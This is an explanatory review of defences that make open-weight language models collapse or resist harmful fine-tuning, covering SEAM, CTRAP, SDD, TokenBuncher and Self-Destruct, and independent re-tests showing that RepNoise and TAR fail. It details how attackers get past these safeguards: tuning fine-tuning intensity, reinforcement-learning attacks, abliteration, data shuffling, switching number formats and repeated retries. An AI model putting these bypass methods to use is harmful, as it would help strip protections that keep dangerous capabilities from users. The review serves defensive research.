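The undefended model became very harmful and lost almost no general ability. The SEAM model never scored above 5.5% for harmfulness, and under the two strongest attacks its general ability fell to about the level of guessing. The results varied little between seeds, with standard deviations for the SEAM model of at most 1.2 points for harmfulness and 1.4 for the zero-shot score.

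In the printed answers, the protected model still gave a fluent refusal to a question about poisons after the second-weakest attack. After the second-strongest, it answered the same question with a long string of words such as "to", "the" and "you", mixed with punctuation. The model therefore collapsed fully only under strong attacks. Under weaker ones, SEAM worked much like an ordinary tamper-resistant safeguard, though the model lost some general ability.

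Wang and colleagues ran the same attacks on six other defences, including RMU, RepNoise and TAR. All six resisted the weakest attack. At the three highest intensities, most of the defended models became much more harmful and largely kept their general ability.

The researchers count a model as compromised if its harmfulness score is above 10% and its zero-shot score is above 30%. By this criterion, none of the eleven attacks they tried on Llama-2-7b compromised it. These were the five above and six others that used 10,000 examples, a different training algorithm or a small set of added weights.

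However, the attacks through added weights did not make the model collapse. In those runs, including two extra ones that added weights to more parts of the network, harmfulness stayed between 5.1% and 8.6%, and the zero-shot score stayed between 43.6% and 48.6%. An attacker who trains this way fails to get harmful answers but keeps a working model.

### Which term causes the collapse

Wang and colleagues trained versions of SEAM with one loss term removed to find out what each term contributes. Without the self-destructive loss, attacks left the model's general ability largely unaffected, so this term causes the collapse. Without the unlearning loss, attacks still reduced the model's ability, but by less. That fits the idea that unlearning prolongs the attack, which gives the damage time to build up. Without the utility preservation loss, SEAM's own training reduced the model to roughly the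 level of guessing.

Weakening the self-destructive loss too much had a similar effect to removing it. With β at a hundredth of its usual value, the second-strongest attack succeeded, giving a harmfulness score of 67.5% and a zero-shot score of 47.3%. The same attack gave scores of 0.0% and 25.1% when β was a tenth of its usual value. The trap therefore seems to need a minimum strength, above which more strength makes little difference.

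The researchers also calculated harmful and benign gradients for 100 batches of each kind and plotted them in two dimensions. In the undefended model, the two groups overlapped. In the RepNoise model, the harmful gradients looked randomly scattered. In the SEAM model, the two groups pointed in opposing directions, more than 90 degrees apart. The plots support the intended mechanism, but the experiments with missing terms are better evidence, because the plots leave out the direction in which the gradients vary most. The researchers excluded that direction because the two groups differed along it in every model, including the undefended one.

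At the second-weakest training intensity, the SEAM model's zero-shot score was 51.5% after training on purely harmless data and 42.7% after training on harmful data. The damage at that intensity therefore depends on what the data contains, which is evidence against the idea that SEAM just makes the weights so fragile that any intensive training would break them. But the model doesn't collapse at that intensity. The same comparison at the two highest intensities would be more informative, since a customer might also want to train intensively on harmless data.

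### Harder tests

Real attackers may not use purely harmful data, and some will know how the defence works. Wang and colleagues tested the defence against several such attacks, mostly on Llama-2-7b.

In one test that mixed harmful examples into harmless ones, SEAM prevented most of the harmful learning without any collapse. With 20% harmful data, the undefended model's harmfulness score rose to 76.6%, and the SEAM model's rose to 9.5%. The SEAM model's general ability hardly changed, from 51.5% with no harmful data to 50.8% with 20%, though the SEAM paper describes it as declining gracefully as the harmful share grows.

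The two-weight example suggests why. If a fifth of the data is harmful, the average gradient is 0.2 × (1, 0) + 0.8 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (−0.44, 0.48). Moving the weights against this gradient by 0.1 times its value raises the harmful loss by 0.044 and lowers the benign loss by 0.064. The harmless data outweighs the harmful data, and because their gradients oppose each other, the step moves the model away from harmful answers. This would protect an honest user with a few bad examples in their data. The tested mixtures contained at most 20% harmful data, so the test doesn't show what happens as harmful data begins to dominate.

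Another test covered kinds of harm that the developer had not anticipated. The researchers trained SEAM on seven of the 14 harm categories in BeaverTails and attacked it with data from the other seven. The four stronger attacks left the model with a harmfulness score of 1.5% or less, and its zero-shot score fell steadily with attack intensity, as in the main test. The weakest attack was more successful, leaving a harmfulness score of 11.7% and a zero-shot score of 49.7%. Both sets of categories come from the same collection and share its style, so this is a fairly easy test of unfamiliar harms.

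The most obvious way to counter a trap that damages general ability is to preserve that ability by training on harmless data at the same time. Wang and colleagues tested this at the second-weakest attack intensity. As they gave the harmless data more influence, the SEAM model's harmfulness score rose from 3.1% to 9.4% and its zero-shot score from 42.7% to 44.6%, while the undefended model's harmfulness score fell from 77.5% to 65.7%. SEAM still prevented most of the harm, but both changes in its scores favoured the attacker, and its harmfulness was highest at the largest amount of influence tested. They name attacks that pursue a harmful task while preserving general ability as a subject for future work.

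Other adaptive attacks did no better:

- An attacker who trained against the self-destructive loss itself, to undo the opposition between the gradients, reached at most 8.2% harmfulness. At the three highest intensities the model collapsed. Wang and colleagues suggest that the path into the trap is hard to retrace.
- Adding random noise to the attacker's steps changed little, so the trap doesn't seem to require the attacker to follow the harmful gradient exactly.
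- Leaving the middle layers untouched delayed the collapse, but harmfulness stayed below 7%.
- Gentler and much longer attacks either made the model collapse or left it just under the threshold, at up to 9.9% harmfulness with a zero-shot score of 39.2%.

SEAM gave almost no protection against abliteration, which disables refusals without harmful fine-tuning and so doesn't set off the trap. The attack succeeded on 98% of harmful prompts with the SEAM model and 99% with the undefended one. Fine-tuning the SEAM model on 500 more varied refusals cut the success rate to 36%, but this is a separate defence that doesn't rely on collapse.

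### Repairing a collapsed model

An attacker might try to repair a collapsed model. Wang and colleagues took a Llama-2-7b model that the second-strongest attack had destroyed and trained it further on 10,000 examples. Its zero-shot score rose from 24.5% to 25.5% with harmless data, 24.9% with harmful data and 25.8% with an even mixture, compared with 51.6% for the original model. Harmfulness stayed at or near zero.

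They estimate that each repair attempt took 50 times as much computing as the attack, and conclude that full repair may take about as much as training a new model, which would remove the reason for using the released one. The experiment shows only that one repair method that uses little computing failed. The attack was a short training run on 1,000 examples, so 50 times its computing is still tiny compared with training a language model from scratch.

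Whether a collapsed model can be repaired also matters less than it might seem, because an attacker who still has the original download has lost only one run. To deter attackers, the trap has to work on every attempt, including those where the attacker has adjusted the intensity of the fine-tuning after earlier failures.

### The paper's criterion and its other results

An attacker who can adjust the intensity of an attack will look for a level that is strong enough to work but doesn't destroy the model. One way to look for such a level is to apply Wang and colleagues' criterion, which is harmfulness above 10% with a zero-shot score above 30%. They applied it to the eleven attacks on Llama-2-7b and wrote that other models behaved similarly, but three cases in the rest of their results meet it.

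| SEAM model | Attack | Harmfulness | Zero-shot | Harmfulness of undefended model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-3b | Second strongest | 17.5% | 40.4% | 77.4% |
| Llama3-8b | Second weakest | 12.6% | 35.5% | 78.0% |
| Llama-2-7b, unseen categories | Weakest | 11.7% | 49.7% | 27.1% |

These breaches are modest, because in every case the SEAM model was much less harmful than the undefended one, and Llama3-8b had lost over a third of its zero-shot score. Hossain and colleagues, who allow an attacked model to lose at most 10% of its general ability, would probably reject both Llama3 cases as too damaged. The unseen-category model, however, had lost almost nothing.

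Several other results fall just below the 10% threshold, with harmfulness scores between 9% and 10% and zero-shot scores of 39% or more. They come from the mixed-data test, the attacker who also trained on harmless data, the long attacks and one attack on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7b. Scores in the main test varied by about a percentage point between seeds, so repeating these experiments could put some of them above 10%. The cut-off is also arbitrary. It seems fairer to say that SEAM usually kept harmfulness at or below about 10% than to say that no attack got through.

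Wang and colleagues argue that answers with high harmfulness scores may still contain no useful information. The classifier tends to react to words such as "yes" and "sure", and it can misjudge broken text. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), which used a similar test on BeaverTails questions, reports that a classifier can flag repeated or garbled text as harmful. This probably explains the strangest result in the SEAM paper, a harmfulness score of 52.5% for Qwen2.5-3b after the second-strongest attack. That model's zero-shot score was 25.7%, about the same as the score of the Llama-2-7b model that wrote only strings of small words, so it was probably writing nonsense and doesn't count as compromised under the criterion.

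The reply is less convincing for the three cases in the table. To support it, the researchers also had GPT-4o judge the answers, and it rated at most 2% of the SEAM model's answers as harmful. But they report this check only for Llama-2-7b in the main test, where the classifier's score never exceeded 5.5%. They do not report it for Llama3-3b, Llama3-8b or the unseen-category test, so it covers no case in which the classifier found a compromised model.

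Some evidence also suggests that the answers in those cases were readable. Llama-2-7b still wrote fluent refusals when its zero-shot score had fallen to 42.7%. Llama3-3b scored only slightly lower, at 40.4%, though scores are hard to compare between models. Outside evidence on the Llama3 family comes from *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, in which Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained their own SEAM version of Llama-3.1-8B on different data. Harmful fine-tuning succeeded against it 73.4% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the undefended model.

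## What other ways are there to trigger collapse?

SEAM makes harmful training damage the model but doesn't specify what the damaged model should become. CTRAP trains towards a chosen end state. SDD tries to cause collapse using only unusual training examples. TokenBuncher targets attackers who use reinforcement learning, and Self-Destruct makes the model's arithmetic fail when it receives a harmful prompt.

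### Collapse to a single word

CTRAP, short for collapse trap, is meant to leave an attacker with a model that answers everything with one fixed word, such as "error". Yi and colleagues measure how close a model is to that state with a collapse loss:

$$\ell_{\text{collapse}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_{\theta}(e \mid x, y_{<t})$$

- e is the fixed word.
- x is a prompt from an ordinary conversation, and y_{<t} is the part of the answer before token t.
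- T is the number of tokens in the answer.

This is the usual training loss with "error" as the right answer at every position, so it is low when the model predicts "error" whatever the conversation is about.

The developer then looks for weights that minimise

$$\ell(\theta; D_{\text{align}}) + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{collapse}}\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla \ell(\theta; D_{\text{harm}})\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on refusals to harmful prompts and helpful answers to harmless ones, which keeps the released model working. The second term is the collapse loss, measured at the weights the model would have after one simulated step of harmful fine-tuning of size α. λ sets how much the second term counts relative to the first.

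Like MLAC and TAR, CTRAP measures a loss after a simulated attack, but its loss shows how well the attacked model can still hold an ordinary conversation rather than how well it does the harmful task.

For a small step, the trap is closely related to SEAM's. Write g_h for the harmful gradient and g_c for the gradient of the collapse loss. Then

$$\ell_{\text{collapse}}(\theta - \alpha g_h) \approx \ell_{\text{collapse}}(\theta) - \alpha\, g_h \cdot g_c$$

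Training can lower the right-hand side by making the two gradients point the same way, so that a step towards harmful answers is also a step towards "error". SEAM makes the harmful gradient oppose the benign one, which has a similar effect. CTRAP needs its first term because training could otherwise produce a model that outputs "error" from the start.

CTRAP simulates only one step, while a real attack takes hundreds, so experiments have to show whether the effect lasts. Yi and colleagues tracked both losses during fine-tuning. On harmful data the collapse loss fell along with the harmful loss, and on harmless data both stayed roughly level. (An appendix to their paper describes the method as seeking a high collapse loss, which contradicts both the formula and these measurements.)

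### CTRAP's results

Yi and colleagues fine-tuned protected and undefended copies of Gemma2-9B on between 100 and 500 harmful examples. The figures are harmfulness scores.

| Harmful examples | Undefended | CTRAP |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.1% | 2.7% |
| 200 | 22.6% | 2.5% |
| 300 | 43.8% | 2.5% |
| 400 | 58.2% | 7.2% |
| 500 | 65.5% | 11.3% |

CTRAP prevented most of the harm at every size. But the model's harmfulness score rose with more data, whereas a collapse that deepens as the attack continues should make it fall. Gibberish misread as harmful probably doesn't explain the rise, because a second score, based on the answers alone, also rose, from 0.5% with 300 examples to 7.1% with 500. The test stopped at 500 examples, so it doesn't show whether the scores would have kept rising.

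On two other models, CTRAP cut the average score over the same five attack sizes from 34.2% to 10.4% (Llama2-7B) and from 22.4% to 1.5% (Qwen2-7B). It also worked when attackers hid harmful examples in harmless data. When a quarter of the data was harmful, Gemma2-9B scored 3.3% with CTRAP and 28.4% without it.

There is less evidence of collapse for these models than for SEAM's. Yi and colleagues show that the collapse loss fell and give a few sample answers, which start with two or three ordinary words and then repeat "error". They did not test the attacked models on general benchmarks, so their results don't show how much ability remained or how it declined during the attack.

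CTRAP is also sensitive to its two settings. The researchers varied each of them on Llama2-7B, using an attack with 100 harmful examples:

| Value of the setting | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, varying λ | 6.0% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 6.9% | 12.2% |
| Harmfulness, varying α | 12.2% | 8.4% | 2.2% | 10.8% | 10.5% |

The default for both is 0.1, and moving either to the next value tested increased the harmfulness score at least roughly threefold. Yi and colleagues suggest that a very small λ makes the trap too weak, while a very large one interferes with ordinary safety training. A badly chosen α makes the simulated step a poor imitation of a real attack. They point out that the same defaults worked on all three models, but a developer can only choose α to suit the attacks it expects.

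### What the provider controls

This matters more for open weights than for the fine-tuning services that Yi and colleagues designed CTRAP for. In such a service, the company chooses the training algorithm, how fast the weights change and how long training lasts. The main experiments hold all of these fixed, and every attack trains a small set of added weights rather than the whole model. An attacker with open weights can change any of these.

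The paper's two harder tests also vary only the data. In one, the attack used 100 harmful examples from a different collection, and CTRAP held the average harmfulness score of the three models to 2.1%. The undefended models scored between 9.4% and 21.8%. In the other, the attack used harmless-looking examples that other researchers had selected because their gradients resemble those of harmful data. CTRAP's average was 1.7%, but this attack was weak even against the undefended models, which scored at most 7.3%.

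Yi and colleagues explain both results by comparing gradients. The gradient of their own harmful data had a cosine similarity of 0.64 with that of the other harmful collection, 0.40 with that of the harmless-looking examples, and 0.01 with that of an ordinary task, classifying film reviews as positive or negative. This suggests that CTRAP reacts to the direction of training, whatever the text looks like. It is also good evidence that a customer can't easily avoid the trap by choosing different data.

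This evidence does not cover someone who controls the training itself. SEAM's tests are a reason for caution, because whether the model collapsed depended on how intensively the attacker trained it and which method they used.

### Teaching the model to change the subject

*SDD* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who can retrain an open model with any data and any loss. Its method, self-degraded defence, is the simplest to build because it needs only ordinary fine-tuning on an odd dataset, without simulated attacks or second derivatives.

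The researchers collected about 8,000 harmful prompts in 14 categories and paired each with a well-written answer to some other question. In their example, a request for help bullying a child online is paired with a short biography of J. K. Rowling. A program compares each prompt with its answer and picks a new answer if the two are too closely related, since a randomly chosen answer could occasionally be useful. After training, the model responds to harmful prompts by changing the subject.

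The idea is that an attacker has to make the model prefer a harmful answer to the one it gave before. Chen and colleagues write this preference as

$$p(y_c \succ y_o \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_o)}}$$

- x is the harmful prompt.
- y_c is the attacker's answer, and y_o the model's original answer.
- r is a score for how good an answer is by the attacker's standard.

Raising this preference lowers the probability of the original answer. In an ordinary chatbot that answer is a refusal, so the attack suppresses refusals. An SDD model originally answers with good general writing, so the attack should suppress that instead.

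This argument has a gap. The attack makes the model less likely to answer a question about bullying with a biography, but that doesn't necessarily make it less likely to write a biography when asked for one. The attacker's answers are also fluent English, so training on them should reinforce some of the same abilities.

Chen and colleagues also offer a theorem, based on a much simplified model that makes predictions from a set of features. Some features are reliable. Others are unreliable, and with probability p they point to a random answer. The theorem treats the attacked model as a mixture of the original model and an ideal harmful one. If those two share no features, the original model's accuracy on general tasks increases with the first quantity below, and the attacked model's accuracy is at most the value that the same increasing function gives for the second:

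$$\frac{v + (1-p)s}{\sqrt{s}} \qquad\qquad \frac{v + v^{*} + (1-p)(s + s^{*})}{\sqrt{s + s^{*}}}$$

Here v and s count the original model's reliable and unreliable features, and v\* and s\* count the ideal harmful model's. Suppose p = 0.5, the original model has 10 reliable features and 1 unreliable one, and the harmful model has 5 reliable and 3 unreliable. The first quantity is then 10.5 and the second is 8.5, so the attack must lower general accuracy.

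The theorem states only that such cases exist when the original model has more reliable features and fewer unreliable ones than the harmful model. Other cases meet the same condition, but damage isn't guaranteed. For example, if the original model has 10 reliable and 4 unreliable features and the harmful one has 5 of each, the quantities are 6 and 6.5, and the limit no longer rules out an improvement. (The last inequality in the printed proof can't hold for any number of features, but the first example shows that the theorem's conclusion can still hold.) The theorem doesn't mention irrelevant answers, so it doesn't show that SDD's training data creates the right conditions.

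### What SDD's tests found

The case for SDD therefore rests on its experiments. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7b-chat on 10, 50 and 100 harmful examples and, following Qi and colleagues, measured the share of answers that received the worst grade. The SDD model's share was zero each time, while the undefended model's was 80.0% after 100 examples.

A score of zero here means only that no answer received the worst grade, so some answers could still be harmful. On the full scale, from 1 (harmless) to 5 (worst), the SDD model averaged between 1.57 and 2.57 after the attacks, while the undefended model averaged between 3.58 and 4.54. Before any attack, the SDD model already averaged 2.14, compared with 1.06 for the original chatbot.

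The results were weaker for Llama2-7b, which had no safety training before SDD. After attacks, 15% to 21% of the defended model's answers got the worst grade, compared with 43% to 57% for the undefended version.

The SDD chatbot's general ability did fall after harmful fine-tuning. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, dropped from 47.0% to 29.3%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. After fine-tuning on ordinary conversations, it scored 49.1%. But Chen and colleagues do not report scores for an undefended model after the same harmful fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues' undefended model lost almost no general ability under attack, which suggests that SDD caused most of the damage, but their attacks used different data.

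The attacked model could also still write sentences. When asked how to kill someone, it replied "The answer is C." When asked for a biography of Sherlock Holmes, it wrote fluently that Holmes was a prolific writer. The model lost competence more than it collapsed into gibberish, which leaves an attacker more to work with than a model that can only repeat one word.

An irrelevant answer is an odd response to a harmful request, so the researchers also trained a version whose irrelevant answers begin with a refusal. It resisted attacks about as well as the version without refusals. Their largest model had seven billion weights, the most their computing resources allowed.

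### When the attacker supplies no answers

SEAM, CTRAP and SDD are all designed to defend against attackers who train on examples of harmful answers. *Token Buncher* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studies attackers who use reinforcement learning instead. It notes that OpenAI also used reinforcement learning when it tested how harmful gpt-oss could become.

In reinforcement learning, the attacker provides harmful questions but no answers. The model writes several answers to each question, and a separate program scores how harmful they are. Training then raises the probability of answers that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest. Suppose three of four answers are refusals that score 0, and the fourth partly complies and scores 1. The average is 0.25, so training makes the partly compliant answer more likely. These small changes add up over many rounds.

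Reinforcement learning is a problem for defences that rely on collapse, because it does little damage to a model's capabilities. The model learns from text that it wrote itself, so its weights may need to change less. Feng and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with training on example answers, using an undefended Qwen2.5-7B and roughly equal amounts of computing. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 78.6% for harmfulness on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 dangerous requests, and 89.2% on school mathematics problems, down from 89.4%. The most harmful model trained on example answers scored 68.1% for harmfulness, and its mathematics score fell to 49.4%.

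Feng and colleagues also ran the reinforcement-learning attack on their own versions of earlier defences. RepNoise ended with a harmfulness score of 75.4%, SEAM with 71.9% and CTRAP with 68.7%, so none of them helped much. The comparison may be unfair to SEAM, because their version may have been a poor copy. It scored only 36.4% on the mathematics problems before any attack, a far larger loss than Wang and colleagues saw on their general benchmarks. Still, all of these defences failed in a similar way on three models and against four reinforcement-learning algorithms.

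### Leaving nothing to choose between

TokenBuncher, the defence that Feng and colleagues propose, exploits the fact that reinforcement learning needs variety. If all four answers to a question are the same refusal, they all score the same, none is above average, and the attacker's training has nothing to reinforce. The researchers prove a general version of this:

$$\|\nabla J(\theta)\| \le C\sqrt{\bar H}$$

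- J is the attacker's expected reward, so the left side is the strength of the push that training gives the weights.
- H̄ is the average entropy of the model's answers, which is low when the model is nearly certain of each next token.
- C is a constant.

As entropy approaches zero, so does the reinforcement learning update, whatever the attacker rewards. TokenBuncher therefore aims to minimise entropy before an attack so that the attack can't get started, whereas TAR aims to maximise entropy after one.

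Lowering entropy directly on a set of harmful prompts did not work well enough. A Qwen2.5-7B model trained this way still had a harmfulness score of 42.5% after an attack. Its answers to unfamiliar prompts sometimes varied, and the attack could build on that variation. So the researchers used reinforcement learning for the defence too. The model answers 10,000 harmful prompts and earns a higher reward when its answers have lower entropy. On 800 harmless prompts, it earns more for staying close to its original behaviour.

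This first part only stalls an attack. The second part, the Token Noiser, is meant to cause collapse if the attack makes progress anyway. Even when a model is nearly certain to refuse, tokens that would begin a harmful answer can be among the most likely alternatives, and an attack that weakens the refusal raises their probability. The Token Noiser therefore trains the model to give the refusal's next token a probability of 99% and to divide the remaining 1% randomly among the others. Qwen2.5 has roughly 150,000 tokens, so each gets less than one ten-millionth on average, too little to affect normal refusals. But if an attack takes probability away from the refusal, much of it should go to random tokens, and the model should write nonsense.

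Across three models, four algorithms and two sets of harmful requests, the defended models' harmfulness scores stayed below 2% after the attacks, while the undefended models scored between 43% and 86%. The researchers also rewrote the WMDP questions as openly malicious requests, to test whether an attacked model could answer them correctly. After the attack, the undefended Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 15.0% to 65.4%, while the defended model's went from 8.1% to 8.0%.

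In TokenBuncher, collapse seems to be the second line of defence. With one algorithm, accuracy hardly moved, which suggests that the attack stalled without collapsing the model. With another, accuracy fell to 4.3%, so the noise may sometimes do damage. When an attacker rewarded entropy to restore variety, harmfulness still stayed below 2%, which Feng and colleagues attribute to the noise turning the output into nonsense.

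Longer attacks and more random sampling had little effect either. The defence was weakest against harmful requests wrapped in role-play and invented scenarios, which it had not been trained on. The defended Qwen2.5-7B then reached harmfulness scores of 13.5% and 14.1% on the two sets of requests. Adding some of this material to the defence training brought both scores to 0.5% or less. As with the patch to TAR, this works only if a developer anticipates the unfamiliar data before release. The theorem doesn't help, because it guarantees a weak push only where entropy is low.

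TokenBuncher also isn't designed to withstand ordinary harmful fine-tuning, and an attacker can start with that and then switch to reinforcement learning. Feng and colleagues tested this combined attack and found that the model lost general ability as it became more harmful. Adding SEAM's self-destructive loss made the decline steeper, and they recommend using SEAM and TokenBuncher together. They acknowledge that the attack can still get harmful-sounding answers from the less capable model.

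### A number too large to store

These designs do nothing until someone retrains the model. *Safeguarding Language Models via Self-Destruct Trapdoor* (Katz, Alon and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, Self-Destruct, that makes even an unmodified model break down when someone gives it a harmful prompt.

The trap depends on how computers store numbers. A floating-point format works like scientific notation, with some bits for the digits and others for the exponent, which sets the number's scale. More exponent bits allow larger numbers. If a calculation produces a number above the format's limit, it overflows, and the computer records it as infinity. Later steps, such as subtracting infinity from infinity, give a result the computer marks as "not a number", and the error spreads through the rest of the calculation.

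| Format | Exponent bits | Digit bits | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.39 × 10³⁸ |
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | about 3.40 × 10³⁸ |
| FP64 | 11 | 52 | about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |

Many open-weight models, including the Llama and Qwen models that Katz and colleagues used, come in BF16. Normal calculations in these models never get near the format's limit.

Self-Destruct changes a single attention head, one of the many small components that determine how much each earlier token affects the current one. The head turns each token's representation into two lists of numbers, a query and a key. It multiplies the current token's query by an earlier token's key, entry by entry, and adds up the results to get a relevance score for the earlier token.

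Katz and colleagues record the model's representations of 500 harmless and 260 harmful prompts. They find directions in which the harmless representations have almost no component, and pick those in which the harmful representations are largest. They then add very large weights along those directions to both the query and the key. For a harmless prompt, these weights are multiplied by almost zero, so little changes. For a harmful prompt, the query and key might each grow to about 2 × 10¹⁹. Each of these fits in BF16, but their product, 4 × 10³⁸, is too large for the format.

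The trigger is therefore the model's internal state as it processes the prompt, and the model usually fails before it produces the first word of an answer. Depending on the software, the program stops with an error or the model repeats one meaningless token, which in Llama-3 models appears as a row of exclamation marks.

The tests covered ten models from five families and four collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. On average, the trap reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from about 20% to about 6%. Mistral-7B improved the most, from 45% to 8%. In a few cases the trap made no difference or made attacks more likely to succeed. One type of attack succeeded 18% of the time against the protected Llama-3.2-1B, compared with 13% without the trap. Harmless questions also sometimes triggered the trap. The protected Llama-3.2-3B failed to answer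 36% of the questions in a test of everyday physical reasoning, compared with 1% for the original.

### Changing the number format

A trap that works by exceeding one number format's limit may behave differently in another format. Katz and colleagues tested only BF16. They expect the same result in FP32 because its limit is almost identical. They did not examine FP64 or the compressed formats often used to run models on small computers.

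Judging by the arithmetic, the product would not overflow in FP64, which can easily hold 4 × 10³⁸, and the model might keep writing with one badly disturbed attention head. In FP16, the added weights are far above the maximum of 65,504, so they would probably become infinities during conversion and break the model on harmless prompts too. Compressed formats are harder to predict, because many of them scale a whole group of weights to fit the largest one, and an enormous weight could cause its neighbours to be rounded to zero. An attacker could therefore disarm the trap by changing the format, and an honest user could set it off the same way. The trap did work the same way on several kinds of Nvidia chip and on Apple's, so the format seems to matter more than the hardware.

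Self-Destruct resists harmful fine-tuning only by making all fine-tuning impossible. Its enormous weights turn the gradients into "not a number" from the first step. This happened with harmful data, ordinary instructions and harmless prompts that never trigger the trap in normal use. A business couldn't train the model on its own documents.

The trap also doesn't last long against somebody who knows about it. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that a user with access to the weights can find and undo the change fairly easily, because the altered values look nothing like normal ones. They suggest using it where the attacker is unaware of the trap or where someone other than the attacker runs the model. Neither is a safe assumption for an open-weight release with a published defence.

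Things other than harm can also trigger the trap. The researchers built versions that collapse when given a secret passphrase, as a way to identify a model. They recognise that users might see a hidden trigger as a backdoor.

### The four designs compared

| Design | How the developer builds it | What sets it off | Main result in its authors' tests | Main weakness or gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRAP | Trains the model to say only "error" after one simulated harmful step | Harmful fine-tuning | Gemma2-9B, 500 harmful examples: 11.3% harmfulness, against 65.5% undefended | The test attackers controlled only the data |
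| SDD | Trains the model to answer harmful prompts with good but irrelevant text | Harmful fine-tuning | Llama2-7b-chat, 100 harmful examples: 0% of answers got the worst grade, against 80.0% undefended | No general-ability scores for an undefended model after the same attack |
| TokenBuncher | Removes variety from answers to harmful prompts and adds noise among unlikely tokens | Harmful reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-7B: 0.3% harmfulness on StrongREJECT, against 78.6% undefended | Needs another defence against ordinary harmful fine-tuning |
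| Self-Destruct | Adds enormous weights to one attention head | A harmful prompt, with no retraining | Ten models: about 6% of jailbreaks succeeded, against about 20% undefended | Blocks all fine-tuning, and an informed user can undo it |

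## Do these defences survive independent tests?

Most results so far come from the defences' designers. Outside researchers have since tested RepNoise and TAR closely, and both failed against attacks only slightly different from those their designers had tried. There is much less outside evidence on the collapse designs. Other teams have tested SDD, CTRAP and SEAM, mostly on copies they trained themselves, and none did well.

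### Running the same attack again

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025) re-examined RepNoise and TAR. The team included Henderson, who had proposed self-destructing models in 2023. They attacked the defended models the original researchers had released, so a badly made copy can't explain the results. They checked their set-up with both original teams. For TAR, they tested only the models meant to lack knowledge of biological weapons.

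The independent tests used only the kinds of fine-tuning attack that each defence was supposed to withstand. Qi and colleagues compare this to how safes are rated. A TL-15 safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, which is a useful guarantee even though it doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts.

The original test programs always presented the training examples in the same order, so repeating an attack always gave the same result. Qi and colleagues' simplest change was to shuffle the examples and run each attack five times.

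With the fixed order, they reproduced the published RepNoise results. With shuffling, the most successful of the five runs made the RepNoise model almost as harmful as an undefended one at two of the three attack intensities. For TAR, they repeated three attacks from the original paper. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two failed completely and that the third raised the model's biosecurity accuracy to about 45%. In the new tests, the best run of each attack raised it above 60%. Before the attacks, the model had scored about 25%, no better than guessing.

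The published figures all fell within the range of the new ones. The original researchers had reported their results correctly, but they had seen only one of many possible outcomes. An attacker can keep trying until one run works. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n runs is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If 30% of runs succeed, for example, an attacker who makes five attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. The attack would probably fail in a single test of the same defence.

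### Small changes, large differences

Qi and colleagues made several other changes, including two that involved no harmful training data.

| What they changed | RepNoise | TAR, biosecurity knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the training data | Published harmfulness of 8% to 13%; close to the undefended level in the most successful runs at two intensities | Two attacks had failed and one had reached about 45%; all three passed 60% in their best runs |
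| Training program | As harmful as the undefended model | Attacks generally succeeded more reliably |
| A small change to the attack's configuration | Not reported | An attack that had sometimes failed now largely recovered the knowledge every time |
| Prompt format, with no fine-tuning | Not reported | First release: from about 25% to over 45%; second release: no such rise |
| Harmless training data in place of harmful data | Harmful answers largely returned | Knowledge largely returned |

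The training program made a difference because both original teams had written their own. Qi and colleagues switched to a widely used program that other developers had improved over several years. A real attacker would probably start with such a program, which is more effective than those used in the original tests.

The change of configuration also suggests that TAR's protection may depend on attacks going wrong in their first few steps. In the attacks that failed, the gradients were extremely large during these steps, and the model's loss jumped. Qi and colleagues suspect that the resulting updates moved the weights far enough to break the model. When a slightly different attack avoided the jump, the loss fell smoothly and the knowledge came back.

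This possibility matters for collapse designs too. A model can break because training started badly or because harmful learning is itself destructive. The two failures look much alike, but only the second would be hard for an attacker to avoid. SEAM is designed to cause the second, but Wang and colleagues made their comparison with harmless data at an intensity too low to fully collapse their models.

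Qi and colleagues also criticise averaging results across attacks. Most of the attacks in TAR's biosecurity test were variations on one method applied to one dataset. Only two trained a small set of added weights, and those were the ones that broke the defence, as Tamirisa and colleagues had themselves reported. Suppose 24 attacks leave a model's accuracy at 30% and two raise it to 60%. The average is 32%, which makes the defence look successful, but a real attacker would use one of the two that worked.

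### Knowledge that was still there

The last two rows of the table suggest that neither defence had removed what it was supposed to. The standard WMDP test gives the model a multiple-choice question and compares the probabilities of the letters A to D. On this test, the first release of TAR appeared to have almost no knowledge of biological weapons. Qi and colleagues then put the same questions in the chatbot's usual input format. The model replied in full sentences, GPT-4o or human readers identified which option it had chosen, and over 45% of its answers were correct.

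Tamirisa and colleagues later released a second version of TAR. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) wrote in an earlier version of their paper that the data the first model was trained to keep had mistakenly included a lot of biology. The second version no longer gave better answers in the chat format, but it often answered harmless biology questions with nonsense.

Tests with harmless training data support the same conclusion. If a model has lost some knowledge, training it on unrelated text shouldn't bring that knowledge back. Yet fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples largely restored the RepNoise model's willingness and ability to answer harmful questions. The TAR model's biosecurity knowledge also largely returned after training on data covering the knowledge TAR was designed to preserve. The RepNoise result is clearer evidence because TAR's data may have included some biology.

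In these tests, the models regained harmful abilities without seeing harmful examples. The simpler explanation, that the defences had only hidden these abilities, fits this result better than Yi and colleagues' argument that a defence has to destroy a model's adaptability. That weakens one argument for collapse, though a model that had truly lost the knowledge might still be able to relearn it.

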